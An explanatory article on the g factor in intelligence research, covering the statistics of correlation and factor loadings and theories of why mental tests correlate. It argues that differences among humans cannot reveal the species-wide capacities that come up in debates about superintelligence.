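# The g factor and the difference between variation among people and differences between species

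## What is the g factor, and why distinguish it from the intelligence that separates species?

The g factor, or g, is a statistical summary of how people differ on mental tests. People who do well on one kind of test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others that seem quite different, such as mental arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. g expresses that tendency as a single number. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the idea in 1904, and psychologists have used and debated it ever since.

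"General intelligence" can mean either g or the ability of humans in general to learn languages, trades, mathematics and much else that no ancestor ever needed. The second is a species-typical capacity, which nearly every normally developed human has and other species lack. g is a measure of how one person compares with another, and it isn't derived from comparing people with chimpanzees. Writers on artificial intelligence sometimes confuse the two meanings, typically when they argue from the lives of high-IQ humans to the powers of a superintelligence, a system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain.

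### Variance, correlation and IQ

Suppose five pupils score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a test. The mean is 5, and the scores differ from it by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 points. The variance is the average of the squared differences, here 20/5 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 2, and is roughly how far a typical score is from the mean.

The same pupils, in the same order, score 4, 2, 6, 5 and 8 on another test. The mean is again 5 and the standard deviation 2, and the ranking is similar though not identical. A correlation measures how well the two sets of scores agree. To calculate it, we multiply each pupil's difference from the mean on one test by their difference from the mean on the other, average these products, and divide by the product of the two standard deviations. Here the products are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 9, which average 3, so the correlation is 3/4, or 0.75. Correlations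 run from −1 to 1, and zero means that scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other along a straight line. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in one test that can be predicted from the other, here 56 percent.

These calculations use only distances from the average. If a year of teaching raised every pupil's score by ten points on both tests, the means would rise from 5 to 15, but the variances and the correlation would not change.

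IQ works on the same principle. A test's publisher gives it to a large, representative sample of each age group, then converts the raw marks to a scale on which every age group has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone one standard deviation above the average for their age gets 115, whatever their raw mark. The earlier pupil with 8 marks, who was 1.5 standard deviations above average, would get 122 or 123. On the bell curve that the scale assumes, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 110 will usually solve fewer problems than an adult with an IQ of 100, because the child is compared with other ten-year-olds. Since the average is always set to 100, it doesn't show how much an average person can do.

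An IQ test can rank people very consistently and still be the wrong instrument for comparing people with anything else. In *The g Factor*, the psychologist Arthur Jensen (1998) put the reliability of typical IQ tests, meaning the correlation between repeated measurements of the same people, at about 0.90 to 0.95. He thought this was higher than the reliability of height and weight measurements in a doctor's office.

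### What Spearman found

Several researchers before Spearman had looked for a link between simple laboratory tests and intelligence and found little evidence of one. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, blamed their methods. At Columbia University, for example, researchers had found an average correlation of only 0.06 between laboratory tests and students' standing in their courses. Spearman pointed out that the examiners gave twenty-two tests to three students at a time in forty-five minutes, and in that time also recorded the shape of each student's nose, ears and lips.

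His own samples were tiny, but he tested them more carefully. The twenty-four oldest children of a Berkshire village school came to his house one by one, on a different day for each sense. He looked for the smallest difference in pitch, brightness and weight that each child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. For intelligence, he gathered three rankings of the same children, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. The common-sense rankings came from the two oldest children, whom he interviewed one after the other so that they could not confer. All nine correlations between the three senses and the three rankings were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38.

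At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow he could use examination results, which he adjusted for age. He also had a ranking of the boys' musical ability and a test of how finely they could tell two tones apart. Practice in music sharpens the ear, so he kept only the twenty-two boys who took music lessons. Their correlations were these:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
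|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

French and English correlate at 0.67. As Spearman noted, the correlation has to be squared to give the share of variation in common, so a boy's English marks predict about 45 percent of the variance in French. More surprisingly, telling two tones apart correlates with classics at 0.66, though it involves no Latin. Correlations of this size still allow exceptions, such as the school's best musician, who stood far from the top in his studies.

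Psychologists now call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. The finding has held up. Ninety years later, Jensen (1994), in *Phlogiston, Animal Magnetism, and Intelligence*, reported no case of two mental abilities that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in a large, unselected sample. The correlations between single test questions are weak, around 0.10 on average when the questions are drawn at random from a large and varied pool. But by the standard formula for combining questions, a hundred questions with that average correlation make a test with a reliability of about 0.92.

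Measurement error weakens correlations, so Spearman devised a correction. He divided the correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the correlations within each group. For the village children, this meant dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives slightly more than 1. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, and other versions of the calculation came out slightly below it. Spearman took the true value to be exactly 1. He concluded that what the rankings of intelligence had in common was identical to what the sensory tests had in common. On his account, all intellectual activity shares "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and each activity adds a specific element of its own. He left open what the shared function was.

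Spearman based this broad claim on only twenty-four children and a correction formula, and his own data already showed that the unity was imperfect. The corrected correlation between two Latin exercises and two French ones was 0.86, so the exercises in each language shared something that those in the other did not. Later researchers found many such clusters. Jensen describes the usual picture as a hierarchy, with narrow factors for verbal, numerical, spatial and memory tests at the bottom, a few broader factors above them, and g at the top because the broader factors also correlate with one another.

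### The one-factor model

In its simplest form Spearman's idea fits on one line:

score on test *j* = loading*ⱼ* × *g* + specific part*ⱼ*

Scores and g are both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The specific part covers everything that affects only this one test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that this part is uncorrelated with g and with the specific part of any other test. On these assumptions, the loading is the correlation between the test and g.

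In this model, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on g. The correlation is the average, over everyone, of the product of each person's two scores. When that product is expanded, every term that contains a specific part averages to zero, and the term with g² averages to the product of the loadings because the variance of g is 1.

Say vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and memory for digits 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42. A psychologist sees only these three correlations and has to work backwards. For vocabulary:

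loading² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8

The loadings of arithmetic and memory each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they cancel. The same method gives (0.56 × 0.42) / 0.48 = 0.49 for arithmetic and (0.48 × 0.42) / 0.56 = 0.36 for memory. Taking the square roots gives loadings of 0.7 and 0.6.

Three tests can't check the model, because their three correlations are just enough to fix the three loadings. A fourth test makes a check possible. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if a single factor is at work, the product of the two pairs' correlations must be the same each time. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47. They are similar,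 which explains his confidence in a single factor, but they differ enough to explain why others doubted it. Rival theories account for the correlations without any single cause.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that is associated with g. In the example the shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, or about half on average. In real batteries, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which opens with the human findings, gives about half for full IQ batteries of 11 to 17 tasks. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a general factor that accounts for 40 percent of the variance in four short tests, using data from some 27,000 people in UK Biobank, a very large British health study. Even with only four tests, the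 researchers had to let the two reasoning tests share variance beyond g to get a fit they found satisfactory.

These percentages depend on the method used to calculate them. The same UK Biobank data give 55 percent with principal component analysis, a related technique that does not try to exclude the specific parts and so includes some of them. In the three-test example, it would give 66 percent instead of 50. This may partly explain why a review such as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range as wide as 40 to 60 percent.

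The choice of tests has little effect on how individuals rank on g. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, if a large group of people takes two different and varied batteries, the two resulting g factors correlate highly. The same review describes the cause of the correlations as still a mystery.

### What "a person's g" means

A person's g is measured in standard deviations from the average of some population, so someone with a g of 0 is an average person who can talk, plan a holiday and learn to drive. The scale has no point that represents zero intelligence, so the model doesn't support the natural habit of speaking of g as an amount of something.

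In the example above, the best guess for someone with a g of 1 is 0.8 on vocabulary and 0.6 on memory for digits. Actual scores vary around these guesses because of the specific parts, which have a standard deviation of 0.6 for vocabulary and 0.8 for memory. If scores follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of people with a g of 1 will do worse than average on the memory test. Nobody could extract g from one person's scores alone, because calculating a correlation requires a group of people who differ.

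Jensen, for decades the best-known defender of g, described a factor as a hypothetical variable, not a tangible thing. He did not think this made factors unreal, and he compared them to gravitation and magnetism, which physicists also know only through what they measure. But he held that factors have no direct implications for how the mind or brain works. Factor analysis sorts the differences between people, and Jensen thought research on mechanisms should start there.

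### A species of giants

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the distinction into the debate about advanced AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that psychologists abstract g from "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The giants are humans, who as a species are far more intelligent than lizards, and the millimeters are the differences in intelligence among people. By human general intelligence he meant the capacity to handle a wide range of tasks that other species cannot even understand, a complex adaptation that exists in every known culture.

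Yudkowsky worried that confusing g with general intelligence leads people to underestimate what AI could do, for good as well as for ill. The word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein, or of a penniless professor with an IQ of 160 next to a billionaire with 120, and they easily conclude that intelligence is only one asset among many. Yudkowsky replied that the other assets people usually list, such as social skill, education and musical talent, are cognitive too. Chimpanzees do not become chief executives, and mice do not compose music. Readers who have only the professor in mind will picture a superintelligence as very good at chess and mathematics, and will not think of one that surpasses humans at persuasion or long-term strategy.

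The image of the giants contains two claims that need different support. The first, that g summarises differences among humans and leaves out what they all share, follows from the definition of g. The second, that these differences are millimetres on the body of a giant, is a claim about size, and it presupposes a scale that can measure lizards, chimpanzees and humans alike. Height has such a scale, but IQ doesn't, because its unit is the spread of human scores. The chapter supports the claim about size with vivid examples, such as putting everyone from the village idiot to Einstein inside a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, but it offers no measurement on a common scale. A reader can therefore accept the distinction and still ask how small the human differences are.

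Yudkowsky later made the point again with birds. People who set out to build the first heavier-than-air flying machine ought to ask how birds stay up at all. It would be odd of them to test many pigeons for speed and turning radius and look for a central "Fly-Q" that predicts which pigeon flies best. Such a factor might well exist, and it would still be a fact about differences among animals that can all fly. He did grant g some value as evidence: if there were no general intelligence, there would probably be no IQ either. But he found the comparison with chimpanzees far more telling, since the one species that can land probes on Mars is also the one that can prove Fermat's Last Theorem. (In the same discussion he takes Spearman's 0.67 between French and English for 67 percent of the variation. The right figure is 45 percent, and his argument does not depend on it.)

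The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes the same distinction between two uses of "intelligence" in his field. Cognitive and evolutionary psychologists often mean abilities that all humans share, while IQ researchers mean differences between individuals. He thinks people confuse the two when they imagine a superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900, a number that has no clear meaning to him. Jensen wrote that psychology would do best to drop "intelligence" altogether "as an intraspecies concept" and work instead with abilities, tests and factors that researchers can define.

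Miller and Yudkowsky both distinguish the g factor from what separates humans from other species, but they disagree about what that is. Yudkowsky thinks humans owe their position to a general capacity that works across very different domains, and that "general intelligence" is the right name for it. Miller reserves that term for the g factor. He thinks that people who suppose humans have a distinct mental faculty of general intelligence seriously misunderstand more than a century of research.

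## Why do scores on different mental tests rise and fall together?

Psychologists agree that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but they disagree about why. There are four main explanations. All tests may depend on one property of the brain, such as how efficiently it works. Tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Improvement in one ability may lead to improvement in others during childhood. Or a few processes of attention and control may limit performance on almost any test. If the first explanation is right, g measures a cause of test scores. Under the other three, g is an index that summarises many things at once, like a price index.

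### One property of the whole brain

Spearman came to think of g as a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists looked for something they could measure. Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed the efficiency with which nerves transmit signals. Both meant a property that affects every ability, rather than a separate ability that people use on every test. Jensen compared the brain to two electric motors that do different jobs but run off the same battery. As the battery runs down, both motors slow at the same rate, so their speeds are perfectly correlated even though they have no parts in common.

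A brain injury can ruin someone's spatial skills and spare their verbal skills, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, consider this strong evidence that people don't use one general ability for both. But such injuries don't rule out a general ability, just as a broken motor doesn't show that there is no battery.

Researchers have not agreed on a single cause of g. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the brain's white matter, the fibers that connect distant regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 percent of the variance in g. Brain size, processing speed and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) also correlate with g.

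### Many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without any general cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate because they share some processes.

Suppose there are 1,000 processes, and a person's strength in one gives no clue to their strength in any other. A test score is the sum of a person's strengths in the processes that the test uses. If each process has a variance of 1, a test that uses 500 of them has a variance of 500, because the variances of independent quantities add up. Now let two tests each use 500 processes, chosen at random. On average, half of the processes in one test, 250, will also be in the other. Only these make the two scores vary together, so the average product of people's differences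 from the two means is 250. Dividing by the product of the standard deviations gives the correlation:

250 / (√500 × √500) = 250 / 500 = 0.5

None of these processes is general. If people take ten such tests, every pair of tests will correlate at about 0.5, but on average only one of the thousand processes will be part of all ten.

Thomson's model also passes Spearman's check for a single factor. In the model, the correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of the shares of the processes they use. Three tests that use 64, 49 and 36 percent of the processes will therefore correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same correlations that a single g produced in the earlier example of vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits. More generally, Kovacs and Conway report that mathematicians have found no statistical way to tell Thomson's kind of model from a general factor.

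In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) simulated a version of the model. He gave 1,000 simulated people 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests, as many as in one edition of the widely used Wechsler IQ scale. Only three of the abilities were part of every test. A single factor still accounted for 48 percent of the variance, and by a standard check, one factor was enough to explain the correlations. Over a thousand further runs, a single factor accounted for an average of 29 percent of the variance. Shalizi thought the model's main fault was that it fit a single factor too well, since real IQ batteries fail the same check.

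Jensen had other objections to Thomson's model. Under the model, the tests with the highest g loadings should be those that use the most processes. But Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people complete patterns of abstract shapes and need very little knowledge, has one of the highest loadings. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards should share many processes, yet they correlate less than vocabulary does with copying designs in coloured blocks. Damage to one ability should also harm every ability that correlates with it, but sometimes it doesn't. These objections are serious if every process counts equally and each test draws on a random set of them, but less serious if some processes matter far more than others or if the correlations arose in childhood.

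### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities correlate because each helps the others develop. They called this mutualism and illustrated it with lakes. If biologists measured the water quality, fish and plants of many lakes, and found that lakes that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, factor analysis would produce a general factor for lakes. The biologists could explain this factor by how the parts of a lake affect one another, without looking for a single "lake energy". In the same way, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better ways of thinking, which in turn make the memory more efficient.

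Their equations come from the study of animal populations. Each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. By itself it would level off at a ceiling set by its own resources, but help from other abilities lifts it higher:

final level = own ceiling + weight × (sum of the final levels of all the other abilities)

In the main simulation, 1,000 imaginary people had 16 abilities each and the weight was 0.05. The ceilings averaged 3 and were independent of one another, so there was no general cause at the start. By the formula, help from the 15 other abilities supplies three quarters of an average ability's final level, so that level is 12, four times the ceiling. Every ceiling now affects every ability, the abilities correlate at about 0.5, and a single factor fits the results well. When the researchers made the weights larger within groups of abilities than between groups, they got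 the hierarchy of factors found in real tests.

In this model, people with the same g may have little else in common. One may have exceptional resources for memory, another for language, and a third may have no weak spots. The model can also account for the evidence from brain damage, since two abilities may be quite separate in an adult brain and still correlate because they helped each other develop. It explains why test scores in the first three years of life barely predict scores at 18. Early levels depend on where each ability starts and how fast it grows, neither of which affects its final level.

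Mutualism requires learning in one area to help with very different ones. Kovacs and Conway find such broad help implausible, and direct evidence for it is still weak. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that learning to connect pieces of information and reasoning about new problems each helped the other develop. A reanalysis, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), disputes that conclusion.

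### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's explanation, process overlap theory, is a modern theory similar to Thomson's. In this theory, tests draw on overlapping processes, some much more often than others. The most important are executive processes, which keep a person's mind on the goal and suppress distractions and tempting mistakes. One of their examples is to choose the next number in the series 2, 4, 8 from 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once, but it isn't on the list. They have to give up the idea of doubling and find another rule, such as adding 2, then 4, then 6, which gives 14. Puzzles about shapes or words can also require people to give up their first idea and find another.

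In Thomson's model, a strength in one process can always make up for a weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this only among processes of the same kind, and they multiply the chances of success across different kinds. Someone with a 90 percent chance of meeting a question's verbal demands but a 50 percent chance of meeting its executive demands has a 45 percent chance (0.9 × 0.5) of answering correctly. Someone with weaker verbal skills (60 percent) but stronger executive processes (90 percent) has a 54 percent chance. Weak executive processes lower scores on tests of every kind, so the scores correlate.

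Among people with strong executive processes, scores should depend more on particular skills, so tests should correlate less. Kovacs and Conway (2019) note in *What Is IQ?* that correlations between tests are indeed weaker among people with higher overall ability. Evidence from brain injuries also fits. In a study by Woolgar and colleagues that Kovacs and Conway cite, damage to the frontal and parietal regions that scans link most closely to executive processes lowered reasoning ability by 6.5 points, while the same amount of damage elsewhere in the brain would lower it by one point.

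Kovacs and Conway don't identify g with these executive processes, because they think there are several and that no single one has to be part of every test. Burgoyne et al. (2022) argue instead that one ability, controlling attention, explains many of the correlations. It had the highest loading on g among the broad abilities they compared. However, a high loading can't show that an ability is the source of the others. In another simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, one process had the highest loading both when it strongly influenced all the others and when all the others strongly influenced it. One weakness of Kovacs and Conway's account, which they acknowledge, is that they have so far defined executive processes only in broad terms.

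### The same g from different tests

g would be of little interest under any theory if it depended on which tests a publisher chose. Earlier researchers calculated g from one set of tests by several methods, and the results correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) point out in *Just one g* that this agreement proves little, because by a 1938 theorem any two weighted sums of many positively correlated scores will be almost the same if all the weights are positive.

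To compare batteries made up of different tests, researchers gave 436 adults 42 tests over six days. Most of the adults were twins who had grown up apart, and the rest were relatives and spouses. The tests came from three batteries, which different teams had designed with different ideas about the structure of ability. The researchers extracted a g factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A later study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), replicated the result with five batteries.

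This rules out the idea that each long and varied battery has its own g. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, an online essay in defence of g, argues that it also counts against Thomson's model, because different tests should sample different processes and so produce different g factors. But the model predicts a single g as long as all the tests draw at random from the same processes. In the example with 1,000 processes, any two tests correlate at 0.5, whether they are in the same battery or different ones. When correlations between batteries are as strong as those within them, the batteries' g factors correlate at 1. The same would happen if we divided the 16 abilities in the mutualism simulation into two batteries. Kovacs and Conway also accept the finding. On their theory, a varied battery averages out the particular skills and leaves mainly the executive processes.

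In 2009 Haier and colleagues reported from brain scans that the areas of grey matter associated with g depend partly on the tests used to calculate it. Kovacs and Conway take this as evidence against a single source of g in the brain. The finding fits poorly with the idea that g has one location, but it is less of a problem for Jensen, whose proposed source would affect the whole brain. The correlations between g and brain measurements are also modest, so we should expect some disagreement between studies.

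### Does g follow from arithmetic?

Shalizi argues that finding a general factor adds no information beyond the correlations themselves. If a set of tests all correlate positively with one another, and their scores are put on a common scale and added up for each person, every test must correlate positively with the total. This is because each test is part of the total and correlates positively with all the other parts. Factor analysis weights the tests more carefully, but it too will always find a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. Shalizi finds a similar factor in data on cars. It correlates positively with price, weight, length, horsepower and almost everything else except fuel economy, and mostly reflects the car's size.

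The size of the factor is also poor evidence of a common source. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and a single factor accounted for an average of 47 percent of the variance, about the same share as g in real test batteries. Even when he kept all the correlations below 0.5, the average was 29 percent. *Beyond Simple Averaging*, a 2026 paper on how to combine IQ scores, still presents positive correlations as implying a common source.

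Shalizi also claims that tests correlate because psychologists design them to correlate and reject new tests that don't correlate with old ones. The evidence is against him, and *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* collects much of it. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone reported finding seven independent abilities, but other researchers showed that his data were compatible with a general factor. J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, and after a correction for this and similar problems, all the correlations were positive. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery thought g had no psychological importance, yet its 29 tests all correlate positively, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73.

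The child psychologist Jean Piaget invented his tasks to study stages that all children go through, not to rank children. When researchers gave 27 of these tasks to 150 children, they still found a strong general factor. However, the sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which tends to inflate correlations. In the data behind *Just one g*, all 861 correlations between the 42 tests are positive.

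The positive manifold is a discovery about people, since it is mathematically possible for those who are good with words to be usually bad with shapes. But once test scores all correlate positively, a general factor follows automatically, so the factor isn't further evidence for a single cause. Shalizi accepts that such a cause might exist, but he compares factor analysis to a watch stopped at twelve, which is no evidence that it's noon even if it is.

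### Cause or index?

Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from measures such as income and education. Nobody earns a high income because of a high status score. Such an index can still be useful, and Kovacs and Conway don't object to using IQ to make predictions. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* points out that height is a similar case. It is the sum of the lengths of many bones, and people really do differ in it.

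The heritability of g, the share of its variation in a population that goes with genetic differences, is weak evidence for g, though some defenders rely on it. Any index made of heritable parts will be heritable too. Shalizi gives the example of adding people's height to the level of fat in their blood. The total is meaningless, but it is heritable because both parts are. Twin studies cited in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* provide better evidence. They suggest that largely the same genetic differences affect different abilities, with genetic correlations close to 1. This is a problem for the simplest version of mutualism. If each ability's ceiling had its own separate genes, the genetic correlations in the simulation would be only about 0.5. To match the twin studies, the model would need some genes that affect many abilities directly.

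Recent studies have used genetic data to test whether g is a cause of test scores or an index of them. Genes should affect scores through g if it is a cause, and directly if it is an index. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025), in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective*, compared these possibilities in four large samples and concluded that g is partly a cause and partly an index. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, propose two gs, a cause-like one behind reasoning and an index-like one behind knowledge. They are trying to explain why reasoning tests as a group are almost indistinguishable from g, even though the individual tests with the highest loadings are usually tests of knowledge, such as vocabulary. The two papers share three authors, so the proposal still needs support from other researchers.

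Other work suggests that g captures much of the genetics but not all of it. *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* examined how 20 traits and illnesses relate to a g factor calculated from genetic data. Fifteen were associated with it. For five, including years of education and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, the results suggested more specific genetic links.

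Research on how children develop is hard to reconcile with the simple form of any theory. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) found that g described well the abilities children had already attained, but did not by itself organise how each child changed. It also found that attention and executive control did not drive change at every age, and that how abilities affected one another varied as the children grew.

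The disagreement matters most to anyone who hopes to raise intelligence. If g has a single cause, then in principle someone could strengthen it, and every test score would rise in proportion to the test's loading on g. On the other views, there is no single cause to strengthen. In Thomson's model, strengthening one of the 1,000 processes by a full standard deviation would add one point to tests that use it, whose standard deviation is about 22, and nothing to the rest. On process overlap theory, better executive processes would mainly help people who had been held back by weak ones.

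Under the index views, abilities could still improve greatly. If all of Thomson's processes became stronger by just 0.045 standard deviations, scores on a test that uses 500 of them would rise by one standard deviation. In the mutualism simulation, increasing the weight from 0.05 to 0.06 would raise the average ability from 12 to 30. But that weight is the same for everyone in the simulation, so it doesn't explain why some people have a higher g than others.

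## Why can differences among people not reveal what all people share?

Psychologists calculate g from the differences between people's test scores, and an ability that everyone has to the same degree creates no differences. The argument has three steps:

1. Factor analysis uses only the variation in scores.
2. What all members of a species have in common does not vary among them.
3. Therefore a factor that comes from comparing members of one species contains no information about what they have in common.

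Differences among people can't reveal what all people share because correlations use only distances from the average, so what the average person can do doesn't affect them. This is true whether g has one cause or many, since any cause of g explains why people differ.

The second step is true by definition, but something that everyone has can still work better in some people than in others. Borsboom and Dolan (2006) give the heart as an example in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*. Differences in g may likewise reflect how well some shared machinery works in different people. But we can't tell from g what that machinery is, how it works or what it allows an average person to do.

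### A population of identical people

The five pupils in the first example scored 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on one test, and these scores had a correlation of 0.75 with their scores on another test. Suppose every pupil's distance from the average on both tests shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so that the scores on the first test become 4.97, 4.99, 5, 5.01 and 5.03. The correlation is still 0.75, because the average product of the differences and the product of the standard deviations shrink by the same factor. The IQs also stay the same, because the publisher rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 15, and the best pupil still gets 122 or 123. Correlations therefore can't show whether the differences among humans are Yudkowsky's millimeters or something much larger.

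If the differences shrank to nothing, so that everyone scored 5 on every test, the variances would be zero and the correlations would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. There would be no positive manifold and no g. Yet these people could still talk, teach their children algebra and build bridges just as well as the average person could before.

A population of identical chimpanzees would also produce no correlations. Their failure on the algebra test would lower only their average score, which factor analysis does not use. If a researcher combined humans and chimpanzees in one sample, the gap between them would produce correlations. But those correlations would reflect differences between species, and nobody could have worked them out from the human scores alone.

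People differ very little in some abilities. Nearly all adults can follow a simple story or give a stranger directions. Such tasks don't help to rank people, so publishers have little reason to include them in adult IQ tests. As a result, the tests omit much of what separates humans from other animals.

### Why having two legs is not heritable

Heritability has the same limitation because it is also a share of variation. Genes direct the growth of legs, yet the heritability of having two legs is close to zero. Almost everyone is born with two, and most people who have fewer lost a leg through accident or illness, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation.

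The example appears in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) by Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They also describe the capacity for language as inherited but not heritable, and they explain how natural selection produces such traits. If a version of a gene helps its carriers have more children, it spreads until everyone has it. The heritability of the trait then falls to zero, although the trait depends on genes as much as before.

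High heritability within groups also does not show that a difference between groups is genetic. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin described a thought experiment in which a farmer takes seeds from one genetically varied sack and sows them in two plots, one with rich soil and one with poor soil. Conditions within each plot are uniform, so all the differences in height within a plot are genetic and the heritability there is 100 percent. But the difference in average height between the two plots comes entirely from the soil.

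Suppose the plants average 60 centimeters in the rich soil and 40 in the poor soil, with a standard deviation of 5 in each. The variance within each plot is 25. In the field as a whole, the gap between the plots adds another 100, because each plot's average is 10 centimeters from the overall average of 50. Genes now account for only 25 of the total variance of 125, or 20 percent.

The farmer can also reverse the result. He sows two different strains, each genetically uniform, in two plots whose soil is equally patchy. Within each plot the heritability of height is zero, but the difference between the plots' averages is entirely genetic. The language gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar. A chimpanzee that grows up in a human home doesn't learn to talk, so the gap must depend on genes. That would be true whether the heritability of vocabulary scores among humans was 0 or 100 percent.

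### Correlations within and between species

The same separation applies to correlations. The covariance of two tests is the average product of the differences from the mean, before we divide by the standard deviations. When a sample contains several species in equal numbers, the covariance has two parts:

total covariance = average covariance within species + covariance of the species' means

Suppose an animal scores 32 on a test where its species averages 30 and all the animals together average 20. It is 12 points above the overall average. The 2 points above its species' average are its own part, and the other 10 are its species' part. We can split its score on a second test in the same way. When we multiply each animal's differences from the overall average on the two tests, then average over all the animals, the products that mix an animal's own part with its species' part cancel out,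 because the animals' own parts average zero within each species. This leaves one term for individuals and one for species.

In a hypothetical example, three species take two tests, and scores on each test have a standard deviation of 2 within each species. Each pair of numbers below gives a species' average on the first test, then its average on the second.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Species' means | (10, 10), (20, 20), (30, 30) | (10, 30), (20, 20), (30, 10) |
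| Correlation within each species | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average covariance within species | 0 | 2 |
| Covariance of the species' means | 66.7 | −66.7 |
| Total covariance | 66.7 | −64.7 |
| Total variance of each test | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Correlation in the pooled sample | 0.94 | −0.92 |

In case A, the tests are unrelated within each species but almost perfectly correlated when the species are pooled, so someone who studied a single species would have no reason to speak of general ability. In case B, individuals who do well on one test tend to do well on the other within every species, yet the species that is best on the first test is the worst on the second. Climbing and swimming could follow a similar pattern, because healthy animals may be better at both than sick ones, while a species with a body made for climbing swims badly.

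The pooled correlations are so strong because 94 percent of the variance (66.7 out of 70.7) lies between species. Correlations within species could take any value from −1 to 1, and the pooled correlation would still be above 0.88 in case A and below −0.88 in case B. Correlations within species may agree with those between species, but researchers can establish that only by measuring both. Some researchers have now tested enough species to look for a general factor among the species averages.

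### The same problem inside one person

The formula also works if we replace the species with people and test each person many times. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing to illustrate how a correlation found among people can reverse within each person. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they are better typists. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes.

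Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, apply this reasoning to intelligence. They imagine Einstein taking an IQ test that asks for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the question, holds the numbers in mind, remembers how to add and tries a few rules. Then he realises that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no separate step for general intelligence. Two people with the same g may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he loses track of the patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

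By contrast, a change in one person's height has the same effect as a difference in height between two people. If Einstein puts on platform shoes, he can reach the same library shelf as a taller person. Borsboom and colleagues don't rule out that intelligence works this way too, but the data behind g can't show that it does, because they come from many people at one time and don't show how any one of them would change.

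The psychologist Peter Molenaar made the general case in 2004 with ergodicity, a concept from physics. The statistics of a group describe each of its members only if the same process, with the same parameters, governs everyone and its averages and variances do not change over time. The particles of a gas are interchangeable, but people learn, age and differ from one another. *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (Molenaar and Campbell, 2009) states that findings about differences between people rarely apply to individuals.

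Molenaar and his collaborators also ran simulations, which Borsboom and colleagues describe. Each simulated person's scores varied over time according to that person's own structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and more for others still. When the researchers compared all the people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted the data excellently, even when most of the people had a different structure.

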